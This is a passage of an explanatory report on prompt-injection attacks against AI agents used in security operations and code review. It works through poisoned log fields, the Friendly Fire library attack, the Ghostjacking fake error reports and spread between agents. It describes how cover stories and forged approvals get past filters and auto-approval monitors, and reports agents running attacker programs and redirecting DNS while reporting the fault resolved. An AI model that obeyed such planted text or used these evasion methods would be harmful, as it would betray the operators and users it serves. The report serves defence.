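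Averaged over all tasks and all four kinds of text, the attack success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with constrained output. This average understates how well a sensible attacker would do, because two of the four kinds of text mostly fail. For the other two, false authority and forged structure, the average rate fell from 50.5% to 23.5%. An attacker who also picked the better of these two for each task would succeed about 30% of the time against constrained output and 26% against the keyword filter. That difference is small enough to be chance, so it isn't clear which defence is stronger.

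Blunt commands failed, although older research suggested they would work. Pandey and Bhujang also wrote a simple simulator based on published findings, and it predicted that blunt commands would fool an undefended classifier 92% of the time. A vendor that tests its product only with such commands is therefore using the test that is easiest to pass.

### Why summaries are the weakest point

To summarise a log entry rather than just label it, a model must decide which facts matter, which to leave out and how to express doubt, and planted text can affect any of these decisions. By the researchers' count, forged structure corrupted 96% of the undefended summaries, although it never led the model to call the entry benign outright. Most of the corrupted summaries omitted the attack or made it sound minor. Software that scanned the summaries for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of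 the corruption.

In one example, the log entry contained an obvious attack on a database, but the model described it as "routine application traffic" that "has been classified as benign". This doesn't fit the researchers' count of zero benign labels, so their scoring of summaries may be rough. The gap between 96% and the other undefended results is probably too large for rough scoring to explain.

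Constrained output helped less than expected because it restricts what the model can write but doesn't change what it has already read. If the planted text has led the model to conclude that nothing happened, the model picks the harmless sentence from the list. In classification, false authority succeeded more often against constrained output (33%) than against structured prompting alone (15%), a gap too large to be chance. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a forced choice between two answers tips doubtful cases towards "benign". They didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't fit well with their list of permitted labels, which also includes "suspicious".

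The weakness of summaries matters more in a chain of agents like the water utility's, where the investigation agent starts from the triage agent's summary.

Corrupted recommendations were rarer than corrupted summaries, but each one does more direct harm, because the model advises doing nothing about a real attack.

### Hiding ten entries at once

An intrusion rarely leaves just one log entry, and a defender may need to notice only one of them. Suppose that an attack leaves ten entries and that each has a 68% chance of getting past the classifier, independently of the others. The chance that all ten get past is

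$$0.68^{10} \approx 0.02,$$

or about 2%. That sounds reassuring, but the entries are not independent if the attacker puts the same text in all of them.

The 68% is an average, and some texts will work better than others against a particular model. Suppose that half of the texts an attacker might write succeed 96% of the time and the other half 40% of the time. The average is still 68%. An attacker who picks one text at random and uses it in every entry now hides all ten with probability

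$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.96^{10}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.40^{10}) \approx 0.33.$$

If the attacker knows which texts work 96% of the time, the chance rises to $0.96^{10}$, or about 66%. The 96% and 40% are invented, but the effect goes in the same direction with other numbers. If $\theta$ is a text's success rate, the chance of hiding all ten entries is the average of $\theta^{10}$ over the texts the attacker might choose. This is never lower than the tenth power of the average $\theta$, and it is much higher when the texts differ a lot.

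Models also tend to repeat their mistakes. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) ran a triage model twice on the same 169 alerts, and both runs gave the same verdict on each alert, although Gemini 4 with reasoning was less consistent.

Attackers still have to find text that works, and they can't see a real SOC's verdicts. They can sometimes infer a verdict from whether anyone blocks them, and they can also test texts on a model of their own. Canale took 227 texts that an automated attacker had written to mislead two Gemini models and tried them on a small model trained for triage. The small model wrongly closed 28% of the attack cases without planted text and 36% to 40% with it, so some of the effect carried over.

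### Newer models and agents with tools

Pandey and Bhujang tested one small, old model on synthetic logs and gave the attacker only one try. Real logging systems also truncate, reformat and re-encode text, which could help or hurt an attacker. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster from the software company Salesforce at the DEF CON 34 hacker conference, tracks which attacker-written fields survive a real company's logging system and reach its agents.

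Canale's November 2026 test is the closest check on a current model. It uses a simulated company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite receive alerts with up to 25 of the events behind them, and decide whether to close each alert or pass it on. Both models have instructions to treat every field as untrusted data.

Blunt commands again had almost no effect, causing flash-lite to close one case and Gemini 4 none. Canale then used another model as an attacker. It wrote text for the fields it could control, saw the verdict and tried again. Of the attacks that flash-lite otherwise caught, this attacker got 22% past it on the first attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 resisted the attacker better, missing 17% on the first attempt and no more in three further tries, though that 17% is only about four of 24 cases.

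The successful texts were cover stories, such as a claim that the operations team had authorised debugging work, or a ticket number given as justification. They resemble Pandey and Bhujang's false claims of authority but contain no instructions, which makes them hard to filter. Telling a model to treat a field as data, not as instructions, doesn't help if the data are false.

Gemini 4 also made many mistakes when no attacker was trying to mislead it. In one simulated run where it triaged every alert, it left 12 of the 39 detected attacks with no open alert, so an attacker may go unnoticed even without writing misleading log entries.

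Agents that can act are also misled more easily by plausible text than by blunt instructions. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, describes attacks on agents that diagnose faults in IT systems and propose or carry out repairs. The attackers deliberately caused errors so that the logs would contain a believable but false explanation of the fault and a harmful fix, such as reverting to an older, vulnerable version of a program. The agents adopted the harmful fix in 90% of 180 trials. Ten standard injection texts all failed in the configuration that was otherwise easiest to attack, and in over half of those trials the agent recognised that the text was malicious.

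The agents often added accurate details of their own to the false diagnosis, such as the exact version of the server software, which made the recommendation more convincing to a human reviewer. Requiring human approval may therefore stop fewer of these attacks than expected, because the reviewer sees a well-documented repair. The attack succeeded somewhat less often against GPT-4.1 (84%) than against GPT-4o (96%), but both models are old. Reformatting gave some protection. One application logged only the URLs of requests, and URL encoding garbled the planted text, which cut the success rate to 82%.

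*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) found much larger differences between models. Shah gave eight models access to cloud logs and the ability to run commands, then planted 32 harmful commands in the logs and tried each one five times. Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted command in 86.2% of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Llama also ran dangerous commands in 44% of trials with nothing planted, so part of its problem is that it treats any command it reads as a task. GPT-4o resisted a crude text in all five trials but obeyed one that cited an internal procedure every time.

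Sonnet never followed the planted instructions, which is encouraging, but nobody rewrote Shah's texts after they failed. In 19.4% of trials, Sonnet ran a dangerous command that wasn't in those instructions. It ran no dangerous commands when the logs were harmless, so the planted text probably still influenced it.

Karanjai and colleagues planted 2,569 hostile entries in a set of 12,847, and their attacks on three production models succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. That rate is higher than in most of the other tests, but it isn't directly comparable because their attackers had broader aims, including false alarms and leaks of information. When they split the planted text across several entries so that no single entry looked suspicious, the attacks still succeeded 76.4% of the time.

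Overall, the difference between blunt and plausible text is largely consistent across newer models and agents with tools. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a test for agents that change network settings after reading inputs such as firewall logs, also bases its strong attacks on fake approvals. Success rates vary far more, and the best recent models resist much better than GPT-4o-mini did. It is unclear whether their summaries are still less resistant than their labels, since Canale measured verdicts, and Shah and Pasquini and colleagues measured actions.

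### Filters and limits on authority

How well a filter performs depends on the text used to test it. Shah found that a Microsoft filter caught one of the 32 planted texts and a Google filter caught none, although both recognised the same texts once Shah removed the surrounding log format. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) used extra model calls to screen everything going into and out of a security agent, which raised detection of hostile text from 25.0% to 94.5% with almost no false alarms. But they tested it by wrapping openly harmful requests from public collections in log lines, and such requests are easier to detect than a false ticket number. Screening also raised the median delay from 0.31 to about 14 seconds, and the researchers recommend against putting it directly in the path of live control.

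Pasquini and colleagues built a defence that works without having to recognise hostile text. It sends harmless marker text through an application to find every log field that an outsider can write to, then replaces the contents of those fields with neutral placeholders before the agent reads them. It blocked every attack they tried and barely affected the agents' ability to diagnose faults. They expect their attack to work on AI-driven SOCs too, but the defence may not transfer as well, because the exact text a visitor typed is seldom needed to repair a server but may be a security analyst's best evidence of an attack.

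The remaining option is to give the model less authority. In Canale's full system, a fixed rule bypasses the model and sends the highest-risk alerts straight to human analysts, which brought 80% of the detected attacks to a person. The automated attacker targeted seven of the rest and twice got Gemini 4 to close the alert, but each of those two attacks had also triggered another alert that the attacker couldn't influence. Here the ten-entry calculation favours the defender, because an intruder can't write every record an intrusion leaves. However, in three new simulations the model erased four attacks, and the system as a whole detected only 17% of attacks of unfamiliar types.

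Koutidis and colleagues instead restrict their agent to a short list of actions, such as blocking an address or disabling a user. Ordinary software checks the agent's choice and writes the command. This prevents attackers from getting their own commands executed, but they could still trick the agent into blocking the wrong machine, which would be serious if that machine ran a pump. They could also still use a cover story to persuade the agent to take no action at all.

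## Code-review agents made to run an attacker's program

A short list of permitted actions can work for an agent that blocks addresses, but it works much less well for one that reviews software, because testing a program often means running commands that nobody can list in advance. Companies use code-review agents to look for security flaws in their own code and in the third-party libraries it depends on. In July 2026, the AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* showed that an attacker can prepare a library so that the agent checking it runs a hostile program. Institute researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf call the attack Friendly Fire.

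### The demonstration

Milanov and Khlaaf added a few files to a copy of geopy, an ordinary library for looking up map coordinates. One was a compiled program, which people can't easily read, that stood in for the attacker's malware. Another was a short script that appeared to run well-known code-checking tools but also launched the program. They included harmless source code so that the program would look as if it had been compiled from that code. They also put a note in the README, the file that introduces a project, recommending the script as a routine security check. Nothing in geopy itself used the added files.

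They then asked an agent to test the project's security. The agent read the README, found the script, inspected the program and its supposed source code, and decided everything was safe. It ran the script, which started the hostile program on the agent's own computer without warning or a request for approval.

The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8, and on OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5. The researchers used the standard settings for both, except that they turned on a mode in which a model approves commands in place of the user (auto mode in Claude Code, auto-review in Codex).

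The AI Now Institute wrote the files for Sonnet 4.6, and the same files worked unchanged on the other three models. In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files weren't part of the official library, and Opus 4.8 noticed that the program didn't match its supposed source, but both still ran the program.

The researchers also asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether geopy contained any prompt injections. Neither model found one, possibly because the README note looked like ordinary advice to programmers. Claude Code did catch a cruder attempt, in which the maintainer of another project had planted an order to delete code.

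### Why automatic approval failed

An agent has to learn what a project does, and how to test it, largely from the project's own files. An attacker who writes those files can therefore shape what the agent considers normal, which the agent then uses to judge whether a command is safe. If the files recommend a script for security testing, running it looks like part of the job. Like the cover stories that fooled triage models, the note contained a false claim, and the agent drew the dangerous conclusion itself.

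A second model that approves commands can catch this mistake only if it has better information than the agent or some resistance to the same deception. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex reviewer sees the user's messages, the agent's updates, and relevant tool outputs. Those outputs can include the text of files the agent has opened, so the attacker's misleading text can reach both models.

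Suppose 10% of attacks fool the agent and 10% fool the reviewer. Only 1% would get past both if their mistakes were independent, but if the same attacks fool both, 10% get through and the reviewer adds no protection. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which several safeguards fail together because they depend on the same thing.

Codex's reviewer also checks only actions that need to leave the sandbox, which limits the files and network connections a program can reach. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that, in an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and got no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. In separate tests, it denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data. But OpenAI's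 testers found ways to mislead it, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee.

Claude Code keeps the model that approves actions from reading much of what the agent reads. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the approving model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the contents of files or the agent's reasoning. A planted note therefore can't influence the approving model directly. A separate scanner checks what the agent reads and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to take control of the agent.

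Friendly Fire got past this design too. The AI Now Institute doesn't report which layer failed, but it was probably because the note contained nothing the scanner would flag as an attack. The approving model then saw a user's request for security testing and an agent's request to run what looked like a security script. It could have examined a program the agent had written during the session, but the attacker's program was there before the session began. Hiding the attacker's text from the approving model makes it harder for the attacker to influence the model, but also gives the model little information about what it is approving.

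In its own tests, Anthropic had found a similar weakness. The approving model let through about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request for a security test can lead to the same error, because the user wants the library tested but hasn't agreed to run a stranger's program.

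### What the demonstration did not measure

Milanov and Khlaaf repeated the attack "numerous times, with success" but give no success rate. They used one library and one type of task, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work across many projects. They stopped once the attacker's program had run and did not try to gain further access. Running the program is already serious because a program usually inherits the access rights of whoever starts it, so the agent acts as a confused deputy.

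In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted hostile code in 20 real projects and gave Codex, running GPT-5.4, ordinary programming tasks in 1,920 runs. They counted an attack as successful if a planted secret reached a server that simulated the attacker's.

| Task given to the agent | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Run the project's tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
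| Add a requested feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% |

The high figure for running tests makes sense because the hostile code was in the test files, which the user had asked the agent to run. Running tests also produced the most successes and the fewest warnings in smaller comparisons with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and another coding agent, although the overall rates varied a lot. Adding security rules to the agent's instructions made it warn users more often but didn't reliably stop the theft. Zhu and colleagues explain that the warning often came after the hostile code had run.

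None of the four tasks was a security review. An agent looking for flaws might be more suspicious, or it might run more of the project's code, so these figures can't substitute for Friendly Fire's success rate.

Attackers can also mislead agents that only read code. *ALIBI* (2026) tested AI vulnerability detectors by adding misleading comments to flawed programs. The detectors readily accepted plausible claims about things outside the code they could see. For instance, an attacker might write that another component already checks the input. Warning the detectors in their instructions gave limited protection against an attacker who kept adapting, but removing comments before the detectors read the code helped substantially.

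### Whether defenders should stop using these agents

The AI Now Institute advises organisations not to use AI agents in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. It says no agent should read untrusted data if it can run arbitrary code, reach sensitive systems or inform security and safety decisions. It doesn't expect better models to solve the problem, because models can't reliably separate data from instructions. It also considers human approval inadequate, because people who approve many requests get tired and tend to trust the machine.

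The demonstration supports only a narrower rule than this advice, against letting one agent both read hostile files and run commands on a computer that holds anything valuable. Taken literally, the advice would rule out even a triage agent that can only label alerts, since a SOC can't avoid reading text that outsiders wrote.

Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI makes much the same objection in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. He agrees that a model update won't fix the weakness, but he would separate the agent's powers rather than stop using AI for defence. The institute also treats AI's advantage to attackers as unproven, which is hard to reconcile with how quickly Claude worked for the intruder at Monterrey.

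The AI Now Institute had told Anthropic and OpenAI about the attack, though the attack fell outside their policies for reporting security flaws. Neither company had responded to ITPro by the time it published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity*.

When The Hacker News (2026) covered Friendly Fire in July, users had to switch auto mode on, which limited how many people were exposed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) then announced that new sessions on the company's individual and team plans would use the mode by default from 14 August, which largely removed that limit.

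Anthropic mainly argues that auto mode does better than the people it replaces. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Anthropic also commissioned a test in which all 720 prompt-injection attempts failed against its newest models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models with no approval check, so this test is little evidence of how well the check works. Anthropic doesn't mention any scenario in which the agent reviewed a hostile library.

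Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that he says got hostile code past auto mode 80% of the time. In a few runs, auto mode also stopped Claude from shutting the program down. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows prompt injection closely, agrees with Rehberger that agents exposed to attackers should run in a sandbox. Anthropic apparently doesn't regard auto mode as a firm barrier either. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the company told Rehberger the real protection comes from isolating the agent and controlling its network access.

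A strong argument for a sandbox is that it doesn't depend on anyone recognising the attack. If the agent works on a disposable machine with no passwords and no route to other systems, a hostile program has little to steal. The AI Now Institute rightly objects that sandboxes have flaws, including recent ones in Claude Code's, but an attacker then has to find and exploit such a flaw as well as get the agent to run the program. According to Anthropic's documentation, users can also run Claude Code's sandbox and auto mode together.

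Agents can also review code without running it. In an example OpenAI published for developers, ordinary software selects the scanners and gives specialist agents excerpts from verified files. The agents never run the project, and a human reviews the result. This removes Friendly Fire's route to the computer, but it may miss flaws that appear only when a program runs, and misleading comments in the code could still affect the findings.

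Giving up AI code review would also carry a risk, because attackers could use similar models to find flaws that defenders miss. According to ITPro, OpenAI says one of its models found thousands of vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. A water utility could reasonably have an agent check a supplier's software on an isolated machine, but it shouldn't do so on the computer where engineers keep the plant's control programs. Even after making auto mode the default, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

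### How common hostile instructions are

The Hacker News found no reports of criminals using Friendly Fire, but others have used or demonstrated related attacks. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* describes poisoned updates to popular software packages that led to the theft of thousands of developers' credentials. The malware ran as soon as a developer installed the update, then prompted the victim's AI agents to look for secrets. In June 2026, a team at Mozilla showed that routine setup steps in a clean-looking project could lead Claude Code to download and run hostile code, according to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026).

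Attackers can also put instructions in the add-ons that agents use. Agent skills are packages of instructions and code that teach an agent a task. MCP servers connect agents to outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard. The security company Ox Security analysed 542,207 software components between July and October 2026, including skills, MCP servers and ordinary code packages. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 22% of flagged MCP servers and 26% of flagged skills contained prompt injection or tool poisoning (planting instructions in a tool that an agent uses). Code that runs during installation or loading, a more traditional warning sign, appeared in 16% of the flagged servers and none of the flagged skills.

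These are percentages of the components that Ox flagged as suspicious, not of all components. If it flagged one skill in a hundred, for example, 26% of the flagged skills would be about one in 400 of all skills. Ox also sells software security, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Its figures are more useful for showing how attackers' methods differ between types of component. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss many of the hostile skills.

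*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills, or about 2%, which is closer to an overall rate.

Hidden attacks on the code-hosting site GitHub seem to be much rarer. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million issues, code submissions and comments for text that agents can read but the site doesn't display to people. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items, and another four in the README files of two million popular projects. The search would have missed Friendly Fire because its note was in plain view. More than half of the attacks they found targeted a project's own agents, such as those that sort bug reports or review code, and one in five named the agent's real tools or output fields.

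Most of the hidden text had a harmless purpose. About two thirds of what Nakibly and Babo found in issues, submissions and comments consisted of markers that projects used to coordinate their own agents, for example by recording which agent had taken a task. In ten projects, 47 of these markers recorded approvals or skipped checks. Anyone who can comment can write a similar marker, so an agent that relies on such markers could mistake an attacker's forged approval for another agent's.

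## When one AI tool vouches for false information to another

An attacker can mislead a real agent into approving false information instead of forging the agent's approval. In August 2026 the Israeli startup Tenet Security demonstrated this with two AI tools for programmers. The first tool read a false error report and repeated the attacker's suggested fix as its own finding. The second tool accepted the finding and ran the attacker's program.

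Tenet presented this at the DEF CON conference as one of several attacks it calls Ghostjacking. These attacks build on Agentjacking, a simpler attack on single agents that the company published on 9 June. Tenet sells software that monitors AI agents and cuts off their access when they behave suspiciously. It launched commercially on 17 June (SiliconANGLE, 2026), so the research also served as advertising.

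### From error report to finding

The Sentry service collects error reports from websites and apps so that developers can see what went wrong. Many of these errors happen on visitors' devices, so a website's code contains a public key that lets any browser send a report. The key gives no access to existing reports, but a stranger who copies it can report an error that never happened and write most of the report's text.

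Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes the June attack. The researchers made a false report look like Sentry's own advice and included a recommendation to run a diagnostic program. When a developer asked a coding agent to deal with unresolved errors, the agent fetched the report through Sentry's MCP server and ran the program with the developer's access rights. The attack worked on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Tenet's program only checked which passwords and keys it could reach, but an attacker's program could have stolen them.

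The agents ran the program even when instructed to ignore untrusted data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*. Barak Sternberg, Tenet's chief executive, told TechSpective (2026) that an agent treats the planted fix as the result of its own investigation, so a warning about outside data never seems to apply. That is his interpretation, but it fits the experiments on misread logs, where cover stories worked much better than commands.

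The August version adds Seer, Sentry's AI agent, which analyses errors and recommends fixes. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that when Cursor queries Sentry about an error, Seer reads the false report and returns an analysis that presents the attacker's fix as Seer's own finding. Cursor then acts on it.

Cursor was using Seer as intended. Sentry's manual tells users that their AI tools can request Seer's analysis and fix recommendations. The security company Snyk had already warned, in an audit dated 2 March 2026 (*sentry-fix-issues*, 2026), that a set of instructions for fixing Sentry errors told agents to rely on material that outsiders could influence, including Seer's analysis.

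### What the second agent can't see

Before Seer reads the report, it is still possible to tell where the suggested fix came from, because it is in a field that the sender fills in and the report arrived through a key that anyone can use. Seer's analysis replaces that text with its own, so the source that Cursor sees, Sentry's tool, is correct but misleading.

The uncertainty also disappears, because Seer's analysis presents the report's untested suggestion for a fix as a conclusion. A human analyst might write "the report recommends this, but I haven't checked it". Without a note like that, Cursor can't tell whether Seer compared the fix with the program's code or just copied it.

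Cursor also no longer has any indication that an outsider wrote the fix. Even a strict rule never to run anything a stranger suggests wouldn't apply, because the suggestion now comes from a tool the developer chose to connect.

Seer's agreement is useful evidence only if Seer would usually reject a false fix. Suppose $E$ means that Seer endorses a fix. The endorsement should multiply the odds that the fix is genuine by

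$$\frac{P(E \mid \text{genuine})}{P(E \mid \text{planted})}.$$

As an invented example, if Seer endorsed 90% of genuine fixes and 30% of planted ones, its endorsement would triple the odds that a fix was genuine. If it endorsed both equally often, Cursor should be no more confident than before. The real ratio between the two rates is unknown because SC Media doesn't report how often Seer adopted the planted fix.

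The demonstration also doesn't show that Seer made the attack more likely to succeed. Coding agents had already run the planted program in June after reading false reports directly. It does show that a second AI between the attacker and the coding agent isn't necessarily a safeguard and can remove information a safeguard would need.

Like Cursor, the response agent in the water utility example acts on information from other agents.

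### A blocked request that changes network settings

In the Cloudflare case, the same agent read the false text and acted on it. Cloudflare carries about a fifth of web traffic and sells a firewall that blocks hostile requests to websites. Many of its customers also use it to manage their domain name system (DNS) records, which tell browsers and mail servers which computers handle a company's website and email.

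Tenet sent a request that the firewall was sure to block. It contained text that looked like a security scanner's report of a problem with the site's DNS records. The firewall blocked the request and, as it should, logged the text word for word. When an analyst asked an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent mistook the text for a real finding. It changed the DNS records to send web traffic and email to the attacker, then reported the problem as resolved.

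The firewall blocked the request as intended, but its record of the request passed the false text to the agent. The attacker didn't need to run a program on any of the company's computers, so antivirus software would have had nothing to detect.

The agent could do this because it had one connection for reading the firewall's records and another for changing settings. Each connection is reasonable by itself. Jeff Brown, an adviser at the security research firm IANS, says that when one agent has both, "every field an outsider can write to becomes a command line" (IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026)).

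Tenet's third target was Datadog, a service that monitors companies' software. The attack was much like the June attack on Sentry. The researchers used a public key to plant a false urgent alert, and Claude Code responded by running their program and sending out cloud passwords.

### Exposure and compromise

Tenet's largest numbers count organisations or keys that an attacker could try to use. They don't count successful attacks.

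| What Tenet found | Number | What an attacker would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations with public Sentry keys that accept false reports | 2,388 | An agent that reads the reports and can run commands, and a user who asks it to look into errors |
| Datadog keys exposed on the web | More than 2,700 | The same, for Datadog |
| Organisations with a possibly vulnerable Cloudflare connection | At least 48 | An agent with permission to change settings, and a user who asks it to review blocked requests |
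| Companies whose AI assistants ran Tenet's test program | More than 100 | A harmful program in place of Tenet's |

Only the last row involves outside code running on companies' machines. It comes from the June tests, and SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* says the companies included a Fortune 100 technology firm. More than 100 out of 2,388 is at least 4%, but that is a success rate only if Tenet sent a false report to all 2,388.

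Tenet also gives a success rate of 85%, but reports differ on what it is a percentage of. The Hacker News (2026) says Tenet tested the attack against more than 100 organisations, which would mean the program ran at about 85 or more of them. SC Media reports that the program ran at more than 100, which would mean Tenet made at least 118 or so attempts. It is also unclear whether an attempt counts as a failure when no agent reads the false report. If those attempts are left out, the 85% measures how often agents obeyed the reports they read, and a real attacker would succeed less often.

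The Cloudflare attack succeeded nine times out of ten against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, in the setup Cloudflare recommends. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* quotes this figure from Tenet without giving the number of trials. With exactly ten trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. The figure also covers only one agent with one model, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

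Shah had found that the same model, Sonnet 4.6, never carried out the commands he planted in cloud logs. The results may differ partly because more effort went into Tenet's text. Shah used a fixed set of commands, whereas Tenet says it had an AI agent write an attack by trial and error. The agent used each refusal to work out what wording the target model would accept, then tried again. The requested actions also differed, and changing a DNS record to fix a reported fault may look more like ordinary maintenance than running a command from a log.

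Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* opens by claiming that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. That seems to confuse using a product with being open to the attack. The article says 42% of these companies use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog, but SC Media reports that only six, or about 1%, are confirmed to have the possibly vulnerable Cloudflare connection. There may be more that Tenet couldn't see from outside.

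PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* describes all the reported Ghostjacking attacks as controlled laboratory tests.

### How the platforms responded

Tenet told Sentry about the June attack on 3 June. Sentry acknowledged the problem the same day but declined to fix the underlying cause, calling it "technically not defensible", apparently meaning that it had no technical way to prevent the attack. It added a filter that blocks one specific piece of text from Tenet's test. *Agentjacking* (2026), a personal essay, points out that Tenet was the only source for this response at the time.

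The filter blocks exact copies of Tenet's test, but an attacker can reword the text. A broader filter would have trouble distinguishing false reports from real ones, because real error messages often contain code, commands and suggested fixes. Matching known text would work even less well in a filter between Seer and Cursor, since Seer may have paraphrased the attacker's suggestion.

Sentry has a good argument about the reports, because its service depends on accepting them from strangers' browsers and it can't check whether each error happened. The argument is weaker for Seer, which Sentry controls. Sentry could, for example, have Seer mark which statements in its answers come only from the text of a report, or stop it from recommending a program that appears only there.

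Tenet also reported its findings to Cloudflare and Datadog in June. SC Media gives the two companies' position only through Tenet, which says that everything fixable was fixed before the August talk and that the platforms acknowledge they can't solve the general problem at their end.

Sternberg compares this to the early years of cloud computing, when providers and customers were slow to agree on who was responsible for which part of security. He told TechSpective that Anthropic doesn't know enough about a customer's business to secure every agent session, while Sentry can't see what an agent does with a report after receiving it. The customer chooses which tools to connect and what they may do, so for now most of the security work falls to the customer.

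### Tenet's remedies

Tenet has released a free tool, agent-jackstop, for Claude Code and Cursor. It blocks outgoing network connections by default, requires human approval for every command, prevents access to stored passwords and tells the agent to distrust what its tools return. The last measure is the weakest, because such instructions didn't stop the June attack in Tenet's tests.

Blocking outgoing connections is probably the most useful measure against the Sentry and Datadog attacks, because it stops the agent from downloading the attacker's program or sending out passwords. But it wouldn't stop the Cloudflare attack, where the agent downloads nothing and changes the DNS records through a connection the company has allowed. Tenet also found a flaw in Claude Desktop's network restrictions that let a malicious document send data out, and Anthropic fixed it before the talk.

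Human approval could stop all three attacks, provided it also covers changes an agent makes through connected services. But a developer reviewing Cursor's request would see a fix that Sentry's own AI had recommended, which looks like a good reason to approve it. IANS recommends requiring approval for high-impact changes, such as those to DNS records and security certificates. That seems more workable than approving every command, because companies make these changes less often and someone can check each one with the people who run the network.

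Tenet says the real fix is software that watches what an agent is about to do and stops it if necessary. Tenet sells such software, but its description of the attacks suggests this will be hard to do well. It stresses that the agents used only access they already had and did nothing out of the ordinary, so monitoring software would have to recognise that one DNS change is malicious when a similar change last month was routine. Sternberg says that distinguishing a legitimate software installation from a malicious one takes business knowledge that the AI labs don't have. A monitor inside the company using the agents might have more of that knowledge, for instance from a list of planned changes that outsiders can't edit.

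IANS recommends that agents reading logs and alerts have read-only permissions and no access to DNS, identity systems or live software. This addresses the Cloudflare attack and needs no special product. IANS also advises giving each agent its own account, because when an agent uses an employee's account, investigators can't be sure which of them made a change.

Limiting an agent to read-only access doesn't prevent an attack if another agent acts on what it writes. Seer only had to give advice for the Sentry attack to work. Sending Cursor back to the original report wouldn't reliably help either, since agents in the June tests read false reports directly and still ran the program. Something other than a language model has to track where each piece of information came from.

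Google DeepMind's CaMeL, a research prototype from 2025, tracks where data comes from. As the *Agentjacking* essay explains, one model sees only the user's request and plans which tools to use. Another model reads untrusted material but can't use any tools. Ordinary software labels every piece of data with its origin and checks those labels against a set of rules before each action. In the Sentry case, the suggested fix would still be labelled as coming from an outsider's report, however Seer had reworded it, and a rule could prevent Cursor from running it.

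That would work only if Sentry and the makers of coding agents agreed on a way to pass such labels between their products. CaMeL's developers also warn that their code probably contains bugs, and the essay estimates that the method could use up to a hundred times as much text processing. An agent under such a rule could still use an error report to decide where in the company's own code to look for a fault, but it couldn't run any program the report recommended.

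## Experiments on how malicious instructions spread between agents

In the Sentry demonstration, an attacker's text passed from one AI tool to another and stopped there. Researchers have also tested whether a malicious instruction can keep spreading, with each agent that accepts it passing it to others. They call such an agent infected, although its language model doesn't change. The instruction sits in text the agent reads, such as its memory file, and can influence the agent as long as it stays there.

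In simulations, malicious instructions have reached nearly every agent in groups of 30. A security operations centre (SOC) pipeline is smaller and more rigid than these groups. The main danger there is that an instruction reaches the one agent with strong permissions, rather than every agent.

### Routes between agents

A compromised agent can affect the others in four main ways. It can send them messages, such as a summary or an approval. It can write to memory they share, such as a case file that other agents read days later. It can alter a tool or data source they all use, such as a list of trusted addresses. It can also mislead the orchestrator, which may then assign the attacker's aims to the other agents as ordinary tasks.

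*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), a paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, gives a more detailed list of 14 attack routes in four categories: three through what a user types, four through tool outputs, four through messages between agents, and three through manipulation of the orchestrator. In the paper's example, a compliance agent reads a tool output containing a planted instruction to approve everything. The agent sends an approval to the orchestrator, which trusts the approval and passes it on without checking it again.

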